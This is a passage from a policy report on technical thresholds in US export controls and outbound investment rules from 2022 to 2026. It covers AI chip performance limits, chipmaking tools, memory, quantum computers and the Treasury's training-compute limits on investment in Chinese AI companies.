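If the only limit had been 4,800 per chip, a designer could have used the H100's technology to make a 200-square-millimetre chip that scored 3,890. Four of these chips would have come within 2% of an H100. BIS said it added the density test because buyers could otherwise get the same power from a larger number of smaller chips.

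Lowering the speed limit to 1,600 for every chip would have dealt with this too, but, as CSET explains, it would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. The V100, for example, dates from 2017 and scores 2,000. Density separates old chips from new ones because newer factories fit more computing into the same area. These newer chips also usually need less electricity for the same work. A buyer can still match an H100's arithmetic with eight V100s, but will pay much more for power.

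The density test makes the small-chip workaround slower and more expensive, as the old computer limits did for clusters. BIS overstated the effect when it wrote that density "prevents" the workaround. At the H100's density, a chip of 82 square millimetres scores 1,595 and needs no licence, and ten of them match an H100. The buyer would have to put them on separate circuit boards, because exporters must add up the scores of all the chips on one board. That would require more cables and mean more waiting for data.

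### BIS's reasons and the objections

Both main limits are based on a commercial product, the A100. The speed limit is just below the A100's score, and Goujon and Kleinhans note that the density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04. The Stanford method would also have involved estimating how much computing particular military jobs need. One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justification for its chip and computer controls. BIS replied that it tries to share such background with its industry advisory committees, particularly in closed sessions. That doesn't help outsiders understand why the speed limit is 4,800 rather than 3,000 or 8,000.

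BIS said in general terms that it was worried about supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and about AI models that help armed forces plan operations, recognise targets or carry out cyberattacks. A commenter objected that China's military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS accepted this for some weapons but insisted that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design weapons. The argument is more convincing for the supercomputers, because a missile would not carry a 700-watt data-centre chip.

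BIS had already set a separate threshold for supercomputers in 2022. It restricts exports for use in any Chinese system that can reach 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. This threshold also covers more systems as chips improve. At Nvidia's published peak speeds, reaching 100 petaflops takes about 5,100 A100s but only about 1,500 H100s. In 2023 BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly count as supercomputers.

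Other commenters stressed the value of trade with China and warned that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers. BIS acknowledged both concerns, but answered that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and the armed forces share technology, makes purely civilian sales hard to identify. This is a reasonable argument for applying the same limit to every buyer, since the separate military and civilian limits of 1996 had worked badly. On Chinese suppliers, BIS said only that it would monitor developments and adjust.

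The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and, for the first time, applied them to companies based on where they are headquartered. CSET interprets this to mean that an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably not get a licence for H100s, while a French cloud company's subsidiary there probably would.

Chinese companies could already design chips that exceeded the limits. The BR100, from the Shanghai company Biren, has a TPP of 16,384, slightly more than the H100. But Biren relied on foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make its chips, and BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. In October 2023, BIS put Biren and another Chinese designer, Moore Threads, on its list of restricted companies.

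Factories can't work out a chip's TPP from customers' design files, which makes the thresholds hard to apply, so BIS gave them features that are easier to check. If a design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked close to the processor, the factory has to investigate further.

### What the score leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if the data were always ready. In practice the processor often waits for its memory, and a simple formula gives the limit:

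attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the memory delivers per second, and operations per byte is how many arithmetic operations the task needs for each byte. The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. For the H20, the figures are 148 trillion operations and 4 trillion bytes a second.

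Training a large model can involve about 300 operations per byte. At that ratio the H100 reaches its peak of 989 trillion operations a second and the H20 its peak of 148 trillion, so the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. Generating text for a few users might involve 10 operations per byte, at which the H100 performs 33.5 trillion operations a second and the H20 performs 40 trillion. BIS had said it was worried about both training and running models. TPP is a fair guide to which chip is better for training, but it ranks the two in the wrong order for running a finished model.

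Gupta and Reddie made a broader version of this argument a month before the 2023 rule. Different kinds of AI model put different demands on a chip, so a designer can build a chip that runs one kind very well but stays below a general limit. They wanted BIS to study particular workloads, rely more on public speed tests, and update its thresholds every two years.

The score also leaves out software. AMD's MI250 scores 16% higher than the A100, but Gupta and Reddie describe AMD's software as far behind Nvidia's and blame this for AMD's much smaller market share. Once BIS dropped the transfer test, the speed of the connections between chips no longer counted either, and Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100.

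A chip's total processing performance (TPP) doesn't depend on the software it runs, so the measure at least avoids a drawback that advisers saw in speed tests in 2000.

### Gaming cards and server processors

BIS used the market test to avoid controlling most gaming cards, but gaming and data-centre chips differ partly in their packaging. Nvidia builds the RTX 4090 and the data-centre L40 from the same chip design. A card with the L40's score requires a notice to BIS if it is a data-centre card, but nothing if it is a gaming card.

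The legal question is whether the maker "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. CSET expected officials and lawyers to look for features such as a high-bandwidth connector, and to read press releases and data sheets. Under corrections the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued the following April, sellers must include such documents with their notices. The answer therefore depends partly on how a company describes its product.

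Researchers including experts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave BIS their personal views in *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024). They called the problem of separating the two kinds of chip "to some extent intractable". They also explained why the gaming exemption matters more for specialised AI models than for general-purpose ones. Training a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost takes thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips. A specialised model for writing code, predicting protein sequences or steering a robot may take only tens or hundreds, and developers can train one fairly cheaply on gaming cards. Several of the military uses that BIS listed look more like the specialised kind.

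BIS asked the public for better ways to decide which chips to control. One idea was to exempt chips that physically can't work together in large numbers. A manufacturer might sell a set of up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with each other but exchange data with anything outside the set at no more than 1 gigabyte a second. Cryptographic keys in the hardware would enforce this limit. The owner could train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones. This would bring back the 2022 limit on transfer rates in a more useful form, since it would apply to the group and not to each chip. It would work only if owners couldn't bypass the hardware restriction.

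BIS probably didn't expect server processors, the general-purpose chips that run websites and databases, to reach the thresholds for years. It left them out of its list of examples under 3A090 but included them in a parallel list for weaker chips. However, the rule applies to any chip with a high enough score, and manufacturers had begun adding units for AI arithmetic to server processors. In a later survey of more than 900 products, CSET found 13 Intel Xeon server processors that appeared to require a notice for export to China. Three processors from the start-up Tachyum and one from Tesla might need a full licence.

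Even calculating the score is difficult, because makers of these processors rarely publish the required figure for operations per second. CSET estimated it by multiplying the number of cores by the operations each completes per cycle and by the cycles per second. Suppose a processor has 64 cores, each completing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and an area of 1,500 square millimetres. At a base clock speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is 1,992 and the seller can export it freely. At a boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz, its TPP is 3,041, its density is 2.0, and the seller has to notify BIS. CSET used the boosted speed where it could, since the rule calls for the theoretical maximum, but noted that BIS had given no guidance on which speed to use.

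There is still a case for controlling these processors. Companies mainly use them to run AI models rather than train them, but every model that a Chinese company runs on a Xeon frees scarcer AI chips for training. CSET thought, however, that controls would push Chinese customers towards Chinese processors, and that American manufacturers could easily get below the limits by disabling the AI units in the versions they sell to China. Intel had already disabled a similar feature in its 2021 desktop processors, first through software and later in the silicon.

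## Thresholds for chipmaking tools, memory and quantum computers, 2022 to 2026

A limit on finished chips achieves little if the restricted country can make its own, so in October 2022 BIS also restricted what American companies could supply to Chinese chip factories. An exporter can use a chip's data sheet to check it against a threshold, but most chipmaking machines can make both old and new designs, and a seller can't tell from a machine's specifications which the buyer plans to make. BIS therefore based the threshold on what the factory produces.

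### Limits on what a factory makes

Under the October 2022 rule, an American company needed a licence to supply almost anything to a Chinese factory if it knew that the factory made one of these:

- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise from the surface of the silicon
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
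- NAND flash, the memory in storage drives, with 128 or more layers of cells

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name once matched a measurable length on the chip but has long been a marketing label, and two companies' "7-nanometre" processes can fit different numbers of transistors into the same area. The number of layers in flash memory is a better measure, because anyone with a good microscope can count the layers in a cut chip.

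The DRAM limit shows the risk of using a label as a threshold. The limit was originally a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, where half-pitch means half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. In the standard layout, a memory cell covers six squares, each one half-pitch wide, so an 18-nanometre cell should have an area of 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres. An industry roadmap gives the same figure. In December 2024 BIS replaced "18 nanometres" with the roadmap's cell area and its memory density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

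The more precise definition left out some of the plants BIS had meant to cover, because factories that sold "18-nanometre" DRAM were making larger cells than the roadmap's theoretical model implied. Six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell-area threshold to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density threshold to 0.20. The new area corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres under the six-squares formula.

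Even a perfectly defined threshold would have been hard to enforce, because it is difficult to find out what a factory makes. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls these factory controls the strictest of the October 2022 package but not necessarily the most effective. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers including SMIC and YMTC had kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that most tools for making 7-nanometre chips can also plausibly make 28-nanometre ones, which the rule allows. A supplier therefore has little evidence for checking a customer's claim that it makes only the older chips.

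BIS responded in December 2024 by relying more on restrictions against named organisations. It lengthened the list of tools that need a licence only for particular buyers or uses, and added 140 companies and other organisations to its list of restricted parties.

### Aligning one pattern with another

Some tools are specialised enough for a threshold of their own. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

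k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather and k depends on the factory's process. ASML's immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon, use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.28, they print features of about 40 nanometres. Since older and newer immersion machines have the same wavelength and aperture, a limit on feature size would cover nearly all of them or none.

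A factory can get below 40 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times and placing each pattern between the lines of the last. This technique is called multipatterning, and according to CSIS it has been critical to SMIC's production of 7-nanometre AI chips for Huawei. Multipatterning depends on overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with an existing one. If the lines should be 20 nanometres apart and the second pattern lands 2 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 18 and 22 nanometres. Each further exposure can add its own error.

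The Netherlands and the United States both used overlay as their metric in 2023 but set different thresholds. The Dutch rule covered ASML's more accurate immersion machines, from about the NXT:2000i upwards. The American rule, which followed in October, also covered somewhat less accurate machines if they were going to a factory that made advanced chips. Berkeley Lab's guidance to staff explains that BIS claimed authority over these Dutch machines by setting the minimum American content for key equipment at zero, so a single American part was enough. In 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to the older models.

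In December 2024 BIS went further and claimed authority over foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS thinks this could conceivably cover every such tool in the world. BIS exempted exports from countries that apply equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the American thresholds, because they could then issue the licences themselves. Japan and the Netherlands were among the 33 exempt countries, but South Korea and Taiwan were not.

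The overlay threshold has the same gap as the computer limits of the 1990s, when buyers could purchase a modest machine and add processors later. A factory can buy a lithography machine just below the limit and improve it. In January 2025 BIS added controls on parts, software and know-how designed to improve the overlay or resolution of machines already in use.

### Memory bandwidth by area

Until December 2024 Chinese companies could freely buy most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that it makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. BIS could have limited the bandwidth of each stack, but a chip designer would then have used more stacks. It chose a ratio instead:

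memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

CSIS puts the limit for sales to China at 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM2, the generation introduced in 2016, delivers 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres, or 2.8 per square millimetre. HBM3 delivers 819 gigabytes a second, so a stack would need an area of 248 square millimetres to meet the limit, and real stacks are less than half that size. Government officials told CSIS that they meant to set the limit just above HBM2. Even HBM2 must go directly to its final user, who may not use it for AI.

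Dividing by area makes more sense for HBM than for processors. A buyer of slow processors can install more of them, but HBM has to sit right beside the processor, where there is little room. A threshold also suits the HBM market because only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in large quantities, which left China few other places to buy it.

The limit covered only memory sold separately. For a few months, until April 2025, Chinese companies could still get memory newer than HBM2 by buying Nvidia's H20, a processor that scored too low for the chip rule. They could not buy the same memory to use with Chinese processors.

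### What a foundry must presume

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. By January 2025 BIS had found that its 2023 warning sign, HBM together with more than 50 billion transistors, missed some chips that exceeded the performance limits. A customer could also order a die, a small piece of silicon, and pay another company to package it into a product above the limit. Some contracts barred the foundry from analysing the customer's design.

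BIS therefore reversed the burden. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. In the January 2025 version of the rule there were three ways out:

1. The designer is one of 33 companies that BIS has approved, such as Apple and Nvidia, or is an "authorized" designer, which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country, has no Chinese parent and lets the foundry report its orders to BIS.
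2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. None of the earlier computer and chip limits had a schedule like this. The schedule spares BIS a dispute over each increase, but it required BIS to guess several years ahead how ordinary chips would develop.

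A node is still a marketing label, but a foundry always knows which of its own processes it is using. BIS wanted measures that companies could verify, and it made the transistor count easy to verify as well:

approximated transistor count = the most transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre × the area of the die

At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30-billion limit corresponds to 300 square millimetres of silicon. Leaving part of the die empty doesn't lower the count. Under the 2023 performance density test, by contrast, extra silicon helped a designer get below the limit, and Nvidia used this for the H20. A small designer who tried the same thing at a foundry would raise the transistor count and trigger the presumption.

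For a while it was unclear whether the foundry rule applied. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the separate AI Diffusion Rule, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. He wrote that exports of unpackaged dies to designers outside China had allowed Huawei to obtain millions of them. BIS (2026) extended the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

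In November 2026 BIS kept the presumption but narrowed the ways to overcome it for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, which ways are affected depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. For some customers, a low transistor count may no longer be enough to overcome the presumption. The rule, which began as a technical test to catch dishonest customers, now depends more on who the customer is.

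### Quantum computers

Regulators set the limits for quantum computers before the machines could do much. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are very sensitive to disturbance, so its operations often fail. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) therefore combines the number of working qubits with the average error rate of a basic operation, the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit depending on the state of another. A computer needs a licence if its error rate is at or below the figure for its size:

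| Working physical qubits | Licence needed at an error rate of |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

The permitted error rises with size because a larger machine can use some of its qubits to detect and correct mistakes in the others. BIS wanted to cover small machines with excellent qubits as well as large ones with poor qubits, because it thought the small ones might be easier to scale up. The last row is crude, since a 2,000-qubit machine that gets one operation in ten wrong still needs a licence. The table leaves out annealing machines, a more specialised type that the Canadian company D-Wave sells with thousands of qubits.

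Britain had announced its 34-qubit limit months earlier, as *UK Cracks Down on Quantum Computer Exports* (Baker, 2024) reported that March. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada introduced the same limits. The British government said that explaining them would be a security risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*, which relays reporting by New Scientist. Christopher Monroe of the quantum computing company IonQ said, "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers." Germany followed in July, and the German research network DFN complained in *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024) that limits covering machines too weak for practical use had no valid official justification.

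The American rule, published in September 2024, partly answers this complaint. BIS explained why it traded size against error, but it justified the choice of 34 qubits only by saying that a near-term generation of computers would reach this level and that doing so showed "a high level of technological sophistication". Reaching that level suggests skilled engineering, but BIS's explanation doesn't identify anything dangerous that a 34-qubit machine could do. An ordinary computer can simulate 34 perfect qubits by storing 2^34 complex numbers of 16 bytes each, or about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server.

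Codebreaking, the best-known danger, would take a quantum computer far more capable than one at the control threshold. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), a Microsoft paper, estimates that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, takes about 1,330 error-corrected qubits and a billion demanding operations, with error rates below 10^-13. The error rate in the table's first row is a billion times higher, and each error-corrected qubit consists of many physical ones. *Estimating the Power of a Quantum Computer* (2025) calculates that at an error rate of 0.1%, a machine needs about 5,000 physical qubits before error correction improves its results.

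The table probably covered very few machines when it came out. *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* (2024) lists a 105-qubit processor from Google, a 280-qubit one from the start-up QuEra and a 1,121-qubit one from IBM, and describes all existing machines of this type as noisy prototypes. To be covered, Google's processor would have needed an error rate of 0.1%, which *Estimating the Power of a Quantum Computer* still called slightly better than the state of the art in February 2025. IBM's was the most likely to be covered, because the limit for a machine of that size is 0.6%, which is easier to meet.

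By 2026, one quantum computer was very close to a threshold in the table. *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) describes Helios, a machine from the British-American company Quantinuum that holds 98 atoms in electric fields and uses them as qubits. Quantinuum gives its error rate as about 0.08%. A machine with 98 qubits is covered only if its error rate is 0.01% or lower, so Helios is not covered. With two more atoms and the same error rate, it would need a licence.

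There is still a case for acting early. If a government sets a limit while the market is small, its companies lose few sales and nobody has a reason to stockpile. Components may also matter more than finished machines at this stage, and BIS could base its component limits on existing products. It restricted refrigerators that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, a figure taken from systems on the market. It also restricted silicon and germanium enriched in certain isotopes, which sellers already ship with certificates of purity.

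More than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States go to temporary residents. BIS wrote that requiring a licence before Chinese and other affected researchers could work with controlled quantum technology would be "devastating" to progress. It instead gave them a general authorisation and required their employers to report on them annually.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement normally set control thresholds together, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Russia has used its veto there to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Like-minded governments therefore agreed on the thresholds among themselves and adopted them separately, and the United States waives its licence requirement for countries with equivalent rules. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists quantum computers, lithography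 equipment and etching equipment among the additions to the European Union's control list in November 2025. Britain aligned its list the following month, as EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reports. This went much more smoothly than the dispute of 1993, when Japan held the supercomputer limit below what Washington wanted, perhaps because hardly anyone was losing sales this time.

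### Which metrics lasted

BIS had to correct its limits soonest where it relied on a label or a customer's statement. The 18-nanometre DRAM limit needed two new definitions, and the foundry rule exists because customers could misstate a chip's score. Overlay and memory bandwidth density make better thresholds in this respect, because buyers care about both and manufacturers measure them anyway. Overlay also corresponds closely to multipatterning, and memory bandwidth density to fast Chinese AI chips, both of which the government wants to prevent.

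A good threshold must be more than easy to check. A chip's transistor count is easy to check, but it measures the chip's size more than its usefulness for AI, and the count that triggers suspicion fell from 50 billion to 30 billion in 15 months. Many countries have adopted the table of quantum computer thresholds almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the thresholds were well chosen, because so few machines have come near them.

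China has begun to set similar thresholds. In October 2025 it announced export controls on lithium batteries above a certain energy density (the energy stored per kilogram). It also claimed authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, make up more than a small share of the value. The following month it suspended both measures for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

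Energy density is a sensible metric by the standards above. Manufacturers advertise it, and it determines how far a drone or an electric car can travel on a battery of a given weight. However, a fixed limit will cover more ordinary batteries as the technology improves. The rare-earth rule resembles the American rules on foreign tools with American content. Its threshold is a share of value, which is unstable. If rare-earth prices double, a motor can cross the threshold without any change in its design.

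## Screening investment abroad by training compute, 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2023, an American venture fund could legally finance a Chinese AI company that BIS would not have allowed to buy an A100 chip. On 9 August, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which told the Treasury to ban some such investments and require notice of others. The order named three technologies (semiconductors, quantum technology and AI) and one country, China, including Hong Kong and Macau. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) set out the details 15 months later and took effect on 2 January 2025.

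Setting a threshold is harder for investments than for exports, because a chip's peak speed doesn't change after the exporter ships it, while an investor mostly pays for work the company hasn't done yet.

### The limits in the Treasury rule

For AI, the rule combines the purpose of a system with its training compute:

| What the Chinese company develops | American investor |
|---|---|
| AI designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Banned at any size |
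| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
| AI trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Other AI designed for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Must notify |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Must notify |
| Other AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Must notify |

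Biological sequence data includes DNA and protein sequences. The compute limit is ten times lower for models trained on this data because they are usually much smaller than language models, and a small model that helps design a pathogen could still be dangerous.

In July 2024 the US Treasury asked for comments on three candidates for each general limit: 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 for notices, and 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 for bans. It chose the lowest for notices, as the National Law Review pointed out, and the middle one for bans. The European Union's AI Act already presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety had used 10^26 for reporting by American developers, and BIS chose the same figure in January 2025 for its short-lived limit on model weights.

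The gap between the two limits is useful because filing a notice requires little of investors and lets the Treasury see which companies are getting bigger. A company whose training runs grow four or five times larger each year, as those of the leading developers had been doing, takes about three years to get from 10^23 to 10^25.

For chips and supercomputers, the Treasury mostly used BIS's thresholds. It banned investment in Chinese companies that design chips above the October 2023 licence limits or manufacture the kinds of processor and memory covered by the 2022 factory rule. It also banned investment in companies that build supercomputers reaching BIS's 100-petaflop threshold. Several bans have no numerical threshold, including those on chip-design software, the main factory tools and advanced packaging. Investors in other companies that design, make or package chips must notify the Treasury.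 Using BIS's thresholds meant the Treasury didn't have to develop its own metrics, but it adopted the 18-nanometre DRAM limit only weeks before BIS replaced it.

The ban on quantum computing has no performance limit either. An American can't invest in a Chinese company that develops a quantum computer of any size, or that makes critical parts such as the special refrigerators. For quantum sensors and networks, the ban depends on the use. Only two months earlier, BIS had published controls on the same machines that did depend on the number of qubits and their error rates. The Treasury's approach makes some sense, because a start-up with a ten-qubit prototype is raising money to build something better, and the prototype's error rate is a poor guide to how good that will be. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, though the Treasury screens investment in them by training compute.

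### Estimating training compute

Few companies publish a total for training compute, but an investor can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. Processing a token takes two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each one.

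DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them, the active parameters, for each token. Calculated from active parameters, its training compute is 33 times the notice limit and a third of the ban limit. An investor who put all 671 billion into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and conclude that the law banned the deal.

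The same calculation works for other models whose developers have published both figures. The last column assumes that the rule otherwise covers the investment and that the model has none of the listed uses.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMap xTrimoPGLM (proteins) | 100 | 1 | 6.0 × 10^23 | Notice |
| Alibaba Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 36 | 1.8 × 10^24 | Notice |
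| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Notice |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 18 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Ban, if Chinese |

None of these Chinese models reaches the threshold for the ban, though several were among the best in the country when they were released. The notice threshold covers even Qwen3-8B, which runs on a good laptop. So in 2025 the two thresholds did little to separate leading Chinese developers from minor ones.

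The limits are also cheap to reach. DeepSeek reported that the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each. At the same efficiency, 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million and 10^23 about $160,000. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the cost of obtaining the chips, but a company that has just closed a large funding round can plausibly pay for a run above the ban limit.

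### What an investor can't know

The investor's duty depends on what it knew at the time of the deal or would have learned from a reasonable inquiry. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), the rule gives investors no way to have the Treasury clear a deal in advance or even give an advisory opinion.

A founder may not know how large next year's model will be. Suppose a company has trained one model with 4 × 10^24 operations and wants money for "larger runs". Funding a run twice as large would be legal, but one three times as large would exceed the limit of 10^25. An investor can ask for a written promise to stay below the limit, but this gives the company a reason to abandon the work it is raising money for, or to keep quiet about it.

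Developers also keep training a model after the main run, with further examples or by rewarding it for correct answers. This used to add little compute. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1, adding roughly 5% to the original run. If a company uses much more compute at this stage, an estimate based on parameters and tokens will be too low, and outsiders will have no public figure to correct it with.

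An investor who learns the facts only after a deal may have to file a notice then. Under the US Treasury regulation, officials can still find that the investor knew the facts at the time of the deal.

Many AI companies don't train a large model. They build products on another company's model, sometimes after adjusting it. The rule defines an AI system broadly enough to include these products, but it makes an exception for companies that adapt a third-party model only for their own internal, non-commercial use.

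### Benchmark and Manus

In April 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus that valued the company at about $500 million. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and booking travel. It had Chinese founders and staff in China, and had built its agent on Anthropic's Claude model and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The Treasury made inquiries about the investment. According to press reports at the time, Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rule didn't cover the deal, partly because Manus had not developed its own model and partly because its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands.

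The wording of the compute limit allows at least three readings of a case like this:

- **Count only what Manus added.** Adapting a 72-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens (an invented but plausible figure) takes about 4.4 × 10^20 operations. The investor has nothing to report.
- **Count the Qwen model underneath.** If it was Qwen2.5-72B, the total is 7.9 × 10^24, and the investor must notify.
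- **Count Claude as well.** Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, but outside estimates for leading American models of that period were mostly above 10^25. The investment would be illegal.

The lawyers' reading is the most natural if the aim is to stop Americans from helping China learn to train advanced models, but it is less convincing if the aim is to deny China useful AI products, since an agent's value depends on everything it runs on.

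Their argument about the Cayman Islands seemed weaker, because the rule also covers companies that have their main place of business in China or are at least half owned by Chinese persons, wherever they are registered. But Manus then moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after that. The Treasury had not fined anyone under the programme by the time Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

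Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) reports that the Treasury imposed its first fine in July 2026 and announced it in October. It fined a different investor, the American company Amidi, $200,000. Amidi is the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play, which helps start-ups find customers and investors. In April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, and Amidi had not notified the Treasury, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). An investment in AI for controlling robots requires a notice whatever the system's training compute, so the Treasury probably didn't have to estimate it.

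### The COINS Act

Until December 2025 the programme rested on emergency powers that any president could stop using. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December as part of the annual defence bill, gave the programme its own basis in law. The existing rule stays in force while the Treasury writes a new one. The law firm Steptoe puts the deadline for the new rule at 450 days from signing, or 13 March 2027.

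The Act extends the programme from China to five more countries: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the Act covers Venezuela only under the government of Nicolás Maduro, and according to the Treasury's fact sheet on its proposed rule, the country doesn't currently qualify. The Act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, meaning missiles and aircraft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The new countries and hypersonics probably change little in practice, because few American venture funds were financing missiles in countries such as North Korea.

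Some of the procedural changes matter more. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes a process for looking into unreported deals and new ways for the government to give investors feedback, which would partly fill the gap Nixon Peabody identified. Congress also allowed an exemption for deals too small to matter.

Congress did not set any compute limits. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) notes that the Treasury may define the technical parameters itself after public comment, and may add technologies.

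### The October 2026 proposal

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop the compute limits and ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Investors would lose the option of only reporting a deal. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) explains that the proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order in September had adopted that name, but the definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is. Rhodium Group reads it as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

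Rhodium Group says the Treasury dropped the limits because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The estimates above fit that explanation. Lowering the ban's threshold to 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also Qwen3-8B. Changing the number also would not have settled what to count for a company like Manus.

A flat ban removes these doubts but produces many more false positives. An American could no longer fund a Chinese company that makes a sorting robot for warehouses, even if the robot used a tiny model. The Treasury would also lose its easiest way of finding out who was investing in small AI companies, because investors would be unlikely to file notices about illegal deals.

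The proposal uses purpose and performance sparingly elsewhere too:

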